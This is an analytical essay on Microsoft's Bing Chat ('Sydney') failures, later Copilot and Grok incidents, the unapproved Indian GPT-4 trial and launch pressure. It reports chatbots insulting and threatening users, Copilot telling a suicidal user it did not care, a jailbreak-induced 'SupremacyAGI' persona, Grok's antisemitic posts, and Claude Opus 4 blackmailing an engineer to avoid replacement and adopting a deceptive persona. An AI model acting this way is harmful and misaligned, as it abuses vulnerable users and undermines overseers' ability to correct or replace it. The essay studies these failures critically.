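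The charge that Microsoft failed both times to test how people would really use the system is harder to rebut. The stress tests on Tay were meant, in Lee's words, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Microsoft did test Bing Chat against hostile use. Sarah Bird, who led its responsible-AI engineering for the new model, described a simulator in which the model played an adversarial user and held thousands of conversations with Bing. Her example of a harm to look for was a request for help planning an attack on a school. A simulated attacker of that kind is unlikely to test ordinary exchanges, such as a user asking when a film is showing and then pointing out that the chatbot has the year wrong.

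After the first week, Microsoft explained the gap by saying that people were using the chat for "social entertainment", a use it "didn't fully envision". That is hard to accept, because the company already had strong evidence that people will chat to a program for hours about nothing in particular. It had judged XiaoIce by how long people kept talking to it, and had described Tay as a chatbot "for entertainment purposes". A user of Zo, Tay's successor, had kept one conversation going for more than a thousand turns.

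Bing Chat repeated Tay's failure as a lapse by the organisation. The faults in the two chatbots were not subtle, and a few hundred volunteers told to tease, contradict and bore each chatbot for a day or two would probably have found both. Microsoft could have made that one change to its testing at little expense. After both failures, it answered that a company can learn only so much without a public trial, and in May 2023 it still called learning from the preview "critical to our success". This is partly true, since a crowd baited Tay for nearly six hours before anyone found the copying function. The lapse would be graver if Microsoft had also received warnings about Sydney in particular, as the complaints from its test market suggest.

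### Copilot in February 2024

A year later, after Bing Chat had become Copilot, users again published hostile replies from the chatbot. In *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, Davalos and Bass (2024) reported that Copilot had accused one user of lying and asked the person never to contact it again. Another user told Copilot that they had post-traumatic stress disorder and that emojis would cause them extreme pain. Copilot used one, apologised, used emojis three more times and wrote that it didn't "care if you live or die".

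Jacob Roach, a reporter, assumed that screenshots of such replies were fake until he tried the emoji prompt himself. In Digital Trends' *‘Take this as a threat’*, he describes 20 or more attempts. In some, Copilot avoided emojis and ended the conversation. In others, it used one at the end of its first paragraph, and each time the rest of the reply turned vicious: "I’m your tormentor. I’m your nightmare." When he asked it to avoid commas instead, it did well. Roach guessed that the talk of trauma and seizures helped trigger the vicious replies. The pattern also fits the way a language model writes, because once a reply contains the thing the user has called painful, a cruel continuation may become more likely than a kind one.

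In the same week, people found a prompt that cast Copilot as a ruler whom users were legally required to worship. According to Neowin, it told one of them, "My name is SupremacyAGI", and called itself the user's superior and master. Microsoft told Futurism, "This is an exploit, not a feature", a comment repeated in *Microsoft Copilot has alternate ‘god-like’ persona*.

Microsoft told Davalos and Bass that it had strengthened its filters and that the behaviour came from a small number of prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems". This fairly describes the SupremacyAGI prompt, and Roach admitted that he too was trying to break Copilot. It fits poorly with the most serious case, in which Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked Copilot whether he should "end it all". Copilot told him that he had a lot to live for, then wrote that perhaps it was wrong and he had nothing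 to live for, and closed with a devil emoji. Fraser denied using any trick, and a person in real danger might type the same question.

This episode is a clearer repeated failure than Bing Chat's was, because the company, the product line and the type of reply were the same, and Microsoft had a year's direct experience of the problem. It also comes closer to a regression, because Microsoft had taken measures in 2023 and the behaviour had become rarer. It was a regression only if those measures had repaired the chatbot itself. Roach thought Microsoft had just added guardrails, which made hostile replies much harder to obtain, and left the underlying chatbot as it was. If he is right, the fault had been there all along and some users had found a way around the guardrails. Microsoft has not published enough about the changes to the model to show whether he is right.

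### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, later came closest to Tay's output. It replies to posts on X, formerly Twitter, and on 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". TIME's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts* (2025) gives an example. After an account posted hateful remarks about children who died in floods in Texas, a user asked Grok which twentieth-century figure would best deal with such posts. Grok replied, "Adolf Hitler, no question", then made an insinuation about the account holder's Jewish-sounding surname.

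Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update late on 7 July put retired instructions back into the text that Grok received. The company's engineers removed lines one at a time to see which mattered, and blamed three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of a post in its reply, and the third told it to answer like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever hate speech was already in a thread. The update was live for 16 hours, about as long as Tay had been. The company then removed the old code and published Grok's system prompt.

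Grok's output resembled Tay's far more closely than Bing Chat's did, and it appeared in public on the same network. Yet it would be odd to say that anyone had repeated Tay's failure. Microsoft had no part in it, and xAI blamed a few bad instructions to a modern language model, which match nothing outsiders have worked out about Tay. If any lapse was repeated, it was xAI's own, because Grok had earlier brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which the company blamed on a rogue employee.

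The incident may also have been a true regression. If xAI had retired those instructions because they made Grok abusive, the update that restored them undid a fix. But xAI did not say why it had retired them, and TIME describes some of the same lines as part of an update on 4 July, only days before the incident, which would leave little time for them to have been retired and then restored.

### Sydney in the training data of later models

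Llama 3.1, a family of language models that Meta released in 2024, is another test of the definitions. People found that the base version of the largest model, which lacks the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant, could write as Sydney. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern calls its samples the most striking of several Sydney-like outputs from models made after Bing Chat.

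Gwern's explanation is that after February 2023, the internet text that developers use for training included news articles about Sydney, posts, and transcripts of its replies. A model that learns to predict such pages also learns how Sydney tends to reply, and the name is then enough to bring back the style. A chatbot attached to a search engine can also pick up this material during a conversation, as Bing Chat did when it looked up Marvin von Hagen and found his posts about its rules. Gwern notes that many of the original conversations circulated as screenshots, which a model trained only on text cannot read, so he expected later models that also train on images to learn more about Sydney.

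The Llama model's output resembled Bing Chat's, but a base model that imitates a well-known character on request is working as intended. Meta had not presented it as a polite assistant, and the persona did not appear in response to an ordinary question about cinema times. The similar output therefore isn't enough to show that the failure was repeated. The case would be different if a finished product adopted the persona unasked. Gwern suspects that this happened with Copilot and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but he says only that the Sydney texts "possibly" influenced them. Copilot developed from Bing Chat, which is the simpler explanation in its case.

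*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. In the study, 12 models wrote animal fables for children, many with a hidden meaning about AI and people. Each model wrote under three conditions: with no system prompt, with the leaked Bing prompt, and with the single sentence "You are Sydney". With 21 pairs of animals and six topics, this produced 4,536 texts, minus some refusals. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly half of the requests that came with the Bing prompt, but played Sydney freely when given only the name. Milička and Bednářová also found one of Bing Chat's habits, strings of short and nearly identical sentences, in fables that recent models wrote when given only the name. They illustrate this with one passage and do not count how often the same models write that way without the name, so the stylistic finding is suggestive at best.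 The corpus also consists of bedtime stories, so it is poorly suited to detecting threats.

Anthropic has documented a published persona that did surface uninvited, though it was not Sydney. Its researchers had earlier run experiments that placed a model in fictional scenarios, one of them involving a chicken producer called Jones Foods, and had released the transcripts. About 150,000 of these ended up in the training data of Claude Opus 4. That model's system card, a report on its testing, describes what happened when a tester typed "How are you?" to an early version and started the model's reply with the label that the transcripts used for private reasoning. The model wrote that it should put the interests of Jones Foods first and dismiss concerns about animal welfare, though nobody had given it such instructions. The training data had included the transcripts without the system prompts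 that explained the fiction, and Anthropic believes the model had learned to fill in the missing prompts. In some cases, according to a passage that Willison quotes, it would "adopt the persona of the deceptive AI" from the experiments.

Further training removed most of this behaviour, and Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model more widely. The company now puts a machine-readable marker in the transcripts it publishes so that developers can exclude them from training data. Journalists' transcripts of Sydney had no such marker, and there are now too many copies for anyone to mark them all.

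A broader claim is that stories about bad AI make models behave badly. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that a new system would replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails said that the new system shared its values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) returned to such behaviour. Anthropic then said it believed the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself, in a post quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company added that the further training it gave its models at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

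Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training small language models from scratch on the same web text and varying only the material about AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was harmful but tempting for an AI with goals of its own, such as avoiding a shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced the figure to 31 per cent. Extra documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51 per cent, and extra documents about well-behaved ones reduced it to 9 per cent.

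So training text about AI can change how models act, but the harm from bad examples was modest. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the extra stories of bad AIs made no difference. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model trained on those stories chose the harmful action less often than the model trained without them, although other ways of adding such documents did have a lasting effect. Tice and colleagues did not study Sydney, and the documents they added made up about 1 per cent of the training text, almost certainly a far larger share than coverage of Bing Chat could make up in any commercial model's data.

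## What Microsoft had been told before the launch

The charge that Microsoft was warned about Sydney contains five claims: someone complained before the launch, the complaint described the behaviour that later made headlines, it concerned the same model, it reached the people who decided on the launch, and they still had time to act on it. A critic must prove all five to show that Microsoft knowingly released a hostile chatbot. If only the first two are true, the company collected useful evidence in its test markets and then lost it, a lesser and probably more common fault.

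### The thread of 23 November 2022

Microsoft had tested chatbots called Sydney before it launched Bing Chat. The company says it began testing in India in late 2020. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023), which summarises a report in The Verge, dates the first public tests inside Bing, in a few countries, to 2021. Outsiders later identified India and Indonesia as two of these test markets.

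On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta started a thread on Microsoft's support forum to complain that the Sydney chatbot, spelled "Sidney" in the thread's title, was misbehaving. Mollman (2023) recounts in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Gupta wrote that Sydney "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." It called a plan to share screenshots futile. In another reply, which Willison (2023) highlighted in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, it described itself as "enlightened and transcendent" and "beyond your feedback".

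Other people added their experiences. Futurism describes a post of 5 December in which a user argued with the chatbot about who owned Twitter. Elon Musk had bought the company in October, but the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still its chief executive. When the user corrected it, it accused the user of spreading disinformation. Semafor quotes a second user, who wrote, "I think this bot either needs to be removed or fixed completely." The customer service representative who answered the thread did not seem to know that the product existed. She wrote that she was "not quite sure" she understood the post and asked whether it had to do with Bing.

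Hardly anyone noticed the thread for three months. On 20 February 2023 Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, posted about it on Mastodon. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, publicised it the next day. Marcus writes in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* (2023) that he first took it for a hoax because it seemed too embarrassing to be true, but changed his mind when he traced the link to Microsoft's website.

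No outsider has authenticated the conversations. Mollman, writing for Fortune, could not confirm that Sydney had produced the replies, and Futurism could not verify the transcripts. Microsoft did not comment on Gupta's exchange when Fortune asked about it, and pointed to a blog post about the new Bing. The forum has since gone offline, and by July 2025 Willison could link only to an archived copy.

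There are still good reasons to believe the thread is genuine. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* reports that the edit history showed no revisions to the question or the replies after their original dates. A hoaxer would also have had to invent Sydney's temper and style eleven weeks before most people encountered the chatbot. Users may have trimmed or embellished what they pasted in, so the thread is stronger evidence that people complained than of the chatbot's exact words.

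### How closely the complaints matched the later behaviour

Gupta's exchange has the same tone as the conversations that testers published in February. Sydney treated a threat to report it as an attack, much as Bing Chat later did with Marvin von Hagen, and it insulted the user. It also had the same habits of phrasing, stringing together short sentences with the same opening ("I do not", "I am", "You are") and offering the user a choice of two insults, such as "foolish or hopeless". Digital Trends also noticed that Bing Chat ended most of its replies with a smiling emoji.

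The argument about Twitter is even closer to the later Avatar exchange. It followed the same course, but the dispute was over a chief executive instead of a date. Two months after that complaint, the leaked system prompt still had no rule for such disagreements.

Gupta's conduct makes the first complaint weaker evidence. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta became more aggressive as the conversation went on, swore at the chatbot and threatened to expose it, so a developer could have concluded that the user had helped escalate a quarrel. The Twitter argument can't be explained that way because, according to Futurism, the user only pushed back against a mistake.

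The match was only partial. The extracts journalists published from the thread contain insults, false accusations and grandiose claims, but no declarations of love and no threats to blackmail or injure anyone. Someone who read them in December 2022 could have predicted the Avatar exchange fairly well, but would have had little reason to expect Roose's conversation.

The thread shows that ordinary users in a test market had already discovered some of the things that Kevin Scott said nobody could have discovered in the lab. He may have been right about the lab, but Microsoft did not need a worldwide preview to learn that its chatbot insulted people who contradicted it.

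### Which model the Indian users met

Microsoft's first answer suggested that the complaints concerned an old product. In February 2023 its spokespeople described Sydney as the code name of "a chat feature based on earlier models". They told some journalists that testing had begun more than a year before, and others that it had begun in India in late 2020. The company added that what it learned had helped inform its work on the new Bing.

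This statement was accurate about the name. A reader of Marcus's newsletter found a 2021 forum post that mentioned a Bing chatbot called Sydney, well before Microsoft could have had the model behind Bing Chat. But the statement did not specify which model was answering questions in November 2022. Anyone who read it quickly would have concluded that Gupta had argued with an earlier program, whose faults showed little about the one Microsoft launched in February.

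More than a year later, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, contradicted that impression. He had resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Roose (2024) reported his account in the New York Times. Kokotajlo said that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, the company's most advanced language model, which OpenAI did not release publicly until March 2023.

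Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023. The NZ Herald's copy of the article still gives only this denial. After the article appeared, Microsoft looked into the matter again and reversed its position. Shaw said in a second statement that some results in a "small flight" on Bing had come from a forerunner of GPT-4. Microsoft uses "flight" to mean a trial of a change on some of a product's users.

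Microsoft had made this admission by June 2024, when the revised New York Times article printed Shaw's second statement. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), from the Indian news site Madhyamam, instead places the confirmation after the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which also covered the Indian test. Madhyamam quotes no new statement from 2026. It probably took the sequence of denial, publication and confirmation from 2024 and attached it to the later article.

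Some people in India talked to an early version of GPT-4 in 2022, and Microsoft later disclosed that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4 too. Gupta was not necessarily one of them. Shaw called the trial small and said it mixed the new model's results with others, so an Indian user in November 2022 may have received replies from an older model, the new one or both. Nobody outside Microsoft can match the conversations in the thread to a particular model.

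The new model is the more likely source of at least some of the replies. They resemble Bing Chat's in temper and in small habits of style, which would be unlikely if an unrelated program had written them. Kokotajlo's account also connects the GPT-4 trial with reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users. But the program in India was an early version, and further training can change a language model's behavior a good deal. The complaints therefore gave Microsoft a reason to check whether the version it meant to launch behaved the same way, although they could not show that it did.

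### What Parakhin's team knew

Mikhail Parakhin was Microsoft's chief executive for advertising and web services, which included Bing. After the hostile conversations became news, he wrote on Twitter that "Sydney was running in several markets for a year with no one complaining", and that the company had received no negative feedback of this type. In a longer version of the tweet, quoted by a commenter on Marcus's newsletter, Parakhin calls the problem "a genuine surprise" and says that the team had been "focusing on accuracy, RAI issues, security". RAI stands for responsible AI, Microsoft's term for its work on ethics and safety.

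The forum thread shows that Parakhin was wrong about the complaints. He later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis, which is compatible with an honest mistake. The support agent's bewilderment suggests that the staff who answered the forum had no link to the chatbot's developers. Gupta did try to complain through the chatbot itself. This is weak evidence that Microsoft knew, though Digital Trends took it as some support, because a request typed to a language model reaches a person only if someone has built a way to pass it on. Sydney's reply that "You cannot report me to anyone" may therefore have been close to the truth.

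Parakhin's reference to a year also makes the silence sound more reassuring than it was. According to Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's vice president in charge of search, OpenAI first shared its new model with the company in the summer of 2022, so by February 2023 the model could not have been running anywhere for a year. For most of that year, Indian users were talking to older programs, and a lack of complaints about those would show very little about the new one. Complaints seem to have appeared within months of the new model's arrival.

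Bloomberg gave a very different account that same month, reporting that Microsoft had "spent months tuning" its chatbot models to fix aggressive or disturbing replies, including the ones users had posted on the forum since November. If that is right, people at Microsoft had the complaints and were working on them before the launch, and Parakhin was either badly informed or misleading the public.

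However, Bloomberg did not name a source for its report of months of tuning. It quoted Microsoft's general statement about Sydney, which said the company continued to tune its techniques, and a line from Microsoft's assessment of the preview's first week. Neither mentioned the complaints on the forum. A reporter could have inferred from the remark about tuning and the dates on the forum that Microsoft had aimed the tuning at those complaints. The report might also rest on a conversation with someone at the company. It makes it more likely that Microsoft knew about the complaints before the launch, but does not prove it.

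One team in a large company can also know something that another does not. Engineers may have seen hostile replies in their logs and adjusted the model while Parakhin saw only summaries that did not mention the problem. Windows Central argued that Microsoft must have been either ignorant of its chatbot's behaviour or negligent in releasing it, but negligence can also cause ignorance. This happens when a company does not pass testers' complaints to its product managers, and the missed cases that Parakhin admitted fit this description.

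Microsoft's secrecy made it harder for outsiders to find the thread. Semafor noted that the company did not at first reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India or what feedback it had collected there, and thought Microsoft's own principle of transparency required it to share at least these basic facts. If journalists had known about the test markets on 7 February, they could have found the thread in the first week.

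### OpenAI's advice to go slower

OpenAI, which had built the model, gave Microsoft a more direct warning. In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the companies' relationship, that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to take more time before putting the new technology into Bing. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* summarises the report and dates the warning to early 2023. OpenAI's staff were concerned about a chatbot that ran on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without further training, and they expected that reducing inaccurate or bizarre replies would take time.

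This warning is the best evidence that somebody at Microsoft heard about the risk before the launch. Unlike the forum thread, it came from specialists, went to Microsoft itself and concerned the model that the company was about to launch. It also described the problem in roughly the right terms, although "bizarre" is a broad word that does not obviously include threats.

The report relied on anonymous sources and did not identify who gave or received the advice, so it cannot show that Nadella or Parakhin heard it in any detail. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to prefer a slower Bing rollout. It had just released ChatGPT, and the Journal reported that the two companies' sales teams were pitching products to the same customers. By June 2023, OpenAI's employees also had reason to remember their advice as clearer than it had been. Suppliers in any industry often ask for more time, and a manager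 might have taken the request as routine caution. Microsoft was eager to challenge Google at the time, and it went ahead with the launch.

According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker's investigation, OpenAI had also given Microsoft earlier advice not to run the test in India, but Microsoft ran it anyway. The summary also says that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time. Both can be true only if the people who gave the advice were below the leadership, or did not learn that Microsoft had ignored it.

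### The safety board that Microsoft bypassed

Microsoft and OpenAI had a formal procedure for decisions like this, which Microsoft (2023) described in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The companies agreed on capability levels at which a new model needs a review before its first release. Staff then document how they looked for, measured and reduced risks, including the results of tests in which people deliberately attack the model. A joint Deployment Safety Board examines these documents. Afterwards, Microsoft separately reviews the product that will contain the model, because filters and instructions can make a product safer than the model alone.

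According to the paper, the companies established the board's processes in 2021, well before the trial in India. Microsoft presented this as foresight because no law required such a review. It listed GPT-4 among the models that had been reviewed, but the passage does not mention that users in India had received replies from an early version before the review.

Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the board had not approved the Indian test in advance. He said he had been told that board members learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and that they then did nothing to stop Microsoft from extending it. Shaw confirmed in his second statement that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, and added that approval came later. He did not address the reports of strange behaviour, which still depend on Kokotajlo's secondhand account.

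If he is right, the reports matter more than the missing signature. The board was a joint body, so any report that reached it had reached both Microsoft and OpenAI, by a route that didn't depend on a support agent. Its members would then have approved the trial after hearing that the chatbot was misbehaving. Neither company has published the date of that approval or the reasons for it, either of which could show whether the board considered the complaints.

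Microsoft's own paper calls for a review before a model's first release or deployment in a product, which seems to cover even a small trial. Microsoft could be defended on the grounds that a small trial is not a release and is meant to find faults before a product goes to everybody, but that defence is weaker because the company had not made sure that it would hear about the faults. Gupta was a member of the public using a search engine, and had no reason to know that part of it was an experiment with an unreleased model.

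Later disclosures dealt mostly with OpenAI's internal politics. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an account of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then took him back within days. According to Windows Central's summary, *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, an independent director learned of the unapproved test in India from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a related incident from the same account. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety body had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that it had approved only one.

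The New Yorker identified the director in the corridor as Tasha McCauley. In the passage, which the newsletter writer Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, told the magazine that "it just was kind of completely ignored". His remark supports Kokotajlo's claim that the safety procedures rarely slowed anything down, but both men signed the same 2024 open letter criticising AI companies, so they are not entirely independent witnesses.

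The test came up in court in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified for Musk's side. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she cited the Indian deployment as an example of Microsoft releasing a version of GPT-4 before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" and to have safety procedures that were reliably followed, though she did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk.

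David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar point about procedure, saying that if something needs a safety review, the review has to happen. Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, according to Piedmont Exedra, to assess as an expert witness how a non-profit should behave if their version of the facts was correct. He did not claim to know whether any particular model was dangerous.

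Campbell's view counts against the more dramatic versions of the story. Musk's side had called her as a witness, and she would have helped its case more by describing the model as dangerous. She distinguished the breach of procedure from the danger of the model, which critics of Microsoft sometimes conflate. A model that poses no great risk to the world can still be unfit to talk to strangers through a search engine. The board reviewed models' capabilities as well as their safety, but it might have approved Sydney on time without noticing that it was rude. Microsoft skipped a check, but that check might not have prevented what happened in February.

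### Whether there was time to act

Gupta's complaint appeared 76 days before the launch of Bing Chat, and the argument about Twitter 64 days before. Microsoft had time to respond in several useful ways, and the easiest was to repeat the experiment. A tester who had read the December post could have asked the current version of the chatbot who owned Twitter, contradicted its answer and seen within minutes whether it became abusive.

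Microsoft introduced the February limits a day after Roose's column. Together with the new instructions, they soon made hostile replies much rarer, and neither change required a new model. An instruction to end a conversation instead of arguing takes up a line or two in the system prompt, and Microsoft could have added it in December just as easily.

The comparison is a little unfair, because in December the company had only one thread with a misspelled title, while by 17 February it had dozens of published conversations and its senior executives were paying attention. A product manager who found the thread might reasonably have attributed it to an older model or an angry customer, since any large trial draws some complaints. But the thread would have been useful if it had only prompted a few hours of testing, even without proving that the chatbot was hostile.

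Microsoft says in its summit paper that testers who were not trying to attack the product "extensively probed" it for risks that could arise in ordinary, harmless use. This description appeared after Semafor and other critics had written, and it weakens the simplest version of their case, that nobody at the company had tried contradicting the chatbot. The testers either missed a fault that users in India had run into within weeks, or found it and believed that the repairs had worked. The second possibility would fit Bloomberg's report of months of tuning. Microsoft has not published the testers' findings.

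OpenAI's advice left Microsoft less time to act. It came in early 2023, at most a few weeks before the launch, and recommended further training, which Microsoft could hardly have completed without postponing a product it was about to announce. The company could still have started with fewer testers or limited the length of conversations, and accepted a less impressive first week.

Two of the five claims are well supported: people in India complained, and what they described closely resembled part of the later behaviour. An early version of the same model probably caused the complaints, though this is unproven. Some warning reached Microsoft through OpenAI, but nobody has shown that the forum posts reached anyone who decided on the launch. Microsoft had time to act on the posts, but very little time to act on OpenAI's advice without delaying the launch.

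### When an event counts as a warning

Calling Gupta's post a "warning" makes this history look simpler than it was for the people involved. The support agent saw a confusing message that might have had something to do with Bing. Marcus read the same post three months later, with Roose's conversation fresh in mind, and saw it as evidence that Microsoft had known.

Gwern draws a general argument from Sydney that would explain this difference. He writes that a "warning shot" is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition it does no serious damage, since otherwise people would call it a disaster. Observers who already fear the technology will see a narrow escape, while others will see a minor, easily patched bug. Gwern gives Parakhin's attitude as an example of the second reaction. People who promise to take a risk seriously after a warning shot are therefore promising only to do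 so once something convinces them.

He adds that early failures are likely to look incompetent, even funny. Sydney's threats to report people to the police amused many readers because it plainly could not carry them out. Each harmless incident then makes the next one seem more normal. Engineers who investigate industrial accidents call this the normalisation of deviance. Staff see a fault, nothing bad follows, and they learn to work around it. After an accident, investigators find many earlier warnings that nobody had treated as warnings.

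The argument describes the psychology well, but it runs together two things that are worth keeping apart, whether an event is evidence of a danger and whether anyone is persuaded by it. An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false:

P(complaint | the chatbot tends to insult users) > P(complaint | it does not)

Several people in a test market reported the same strange insults, which was far more likely to happen if the chatbot had a habit of producing them. Their posts were therefore evidence of that habit in November 2022, whether or not anyone at Microsoft read them. It is not merely hindsight for investigators to say that the company had this evidence and failed to use it.

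Before the launch, Microsoft had to decide whether a search engine was ready for the public, and Sydney's tendency to abuse people who corrected it mattered enough on its own to that decision. Gwern could answer that the size of the danger is still open to dispute, and he would be right about AI in general. Two people may agree that Sydney was likely to insult its users and disagree completely about whether this foreshadows a catastrophe. But Microsoft did not have to settle that question before the launch.

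An organisation can also decide beforehand what it will treat as a warning. For example, any report of a chatbot threatening or insulting a tester could trigger a review and delay the launch until the review is complete. Such a rule avoids the circle that Gwern describes, because it applies even if nobody is alarmed. Companies can ignore their own rules, as Microsoft did when it ran the Indian trial without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. But outsiders can establish that a company skipped a required review even if they disagree with it about how dangerous the model was.

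## Competition with Google and the decision to launch

Microsoft could have missed the complaints from India through poor organisation alone, but its critics usually said it launched when it did because it was hurrying to beat Google. Every software company wants to release its products soon, so signs of ambition are weak evidence of this. Launch pressure is anything that makes a company so unwilling to delay a release that it changes what it tests or repairs beforehand. If managers badly want to beat a rival but still finish every planned test and repair, the rivalry hasn't harmed the product.

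Evidence of launch pressure would include the people who chose the date saying that they could not wait, or the company bringing the date forward, dropping or shortening a test, or overruling staff who asked for more time. Statements about rivals are the easiest evidence to find but the weakest, because they show that the company thought delay would hurt it, not that anyone tested less as a result.

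### How a race can reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why developers who all dislike risk may still take a lot of it. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

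A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, that the leader is 0.4 ahead and that enmity is 0.8. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, the second team can overtake it by setting its own safety just below 0.5. Winning that way is worth almost 0.5 to the second team, whereas letting the leader win is worth only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The second team therefore cuts its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own to stay in front. This stops when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.5. To overtake it now, the second team would have to go below 0.1, and it can get 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 by staying behind. The general rule, up to a maximum of 1, is:

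leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

In this example the leader wins, with an even chance of disaster. If its lead were only 0.2, its safety would fall to 0.25. If the lead stayed at 0.4 but enmity fell to 0.4, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In one case, two teams are at maximum enmity, and their capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is one half. If both know both capabilities, the average risk rises to two thirds, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions.

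The model was meant for AI that would transform the world, but Armstrong and colleagues say it can apply to other technologies where being first brings a large advantage. A summary on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, adds the condition that teams can speed up by relaxing their precautions. Microsoft probably met this second condition, since the further training that OpenAI recommended would have taken time. It is more doubtful that being first brought a large advantage in search. The point about information also has a parallel here, because the release of ChatGPT showed every competitor at once how far OpenAI had got.

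The model fits badly in other respects. It has one winner and a finish line, whereas several search engines can share a market for decades. Its disasters are final and equally bad for everyone, but Microsoft was able to limit Bing Chat's conversations ten days after the launch, and the episode did Google no obvious harm. The model also treats safety work purely as a disadvantage to the team that does it. Insulting users makes a search engine worse, so Microsoft had a commercial reason to fix the fault as well as a reason to hurry. The model shows how sensible managers could accept more risk because they believed they were in a race, but historical evidence is needed to establish whether Microsoft's managers did so.

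### From ChatGPT to the fall in Alphabet's shares

Microsoft planned a chatbot for Bing before the public became excited about chatbots. Nadella first tried OpenAI's new model in the summer of 2022. He told Patel, the editor of The Verge, in *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search* that he asked it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then into English, and decided that it would be "a game-changer" for search. He then pushed every product team at Microsoft to adopt AI, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times article that draws on internal documents and 15 current and former employees of the two companies.

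OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Google had announced a similar chatbot, Meena, in 2020 but judged it too risky to release. After ChatGPT's release, Google entered a "code red", according to ITPro's *Internal emails reveal the fear that prompted Microsoft's OpenAI investment*, and moved staff to AI products. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the council reviewing sensitive technology that chief executive Sundar Pichai was pushing hard for a release.

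On Monday 6 February 2023, Google announced its chatbot, Bard. It opened Bard to selected testers and, as TechCentral reported, promised it to the public "in the coming weeks". Microsoft presented Bing Chat at its headquarters the next day. On Wednesday, Google held an event in Paris that offered few new details, and Reuters pointed out that in a promotional video, Bard had wrongly answered a question about the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9 per cent that day, a loss that Fortune (2023) put at nearly $100 billion in market value.

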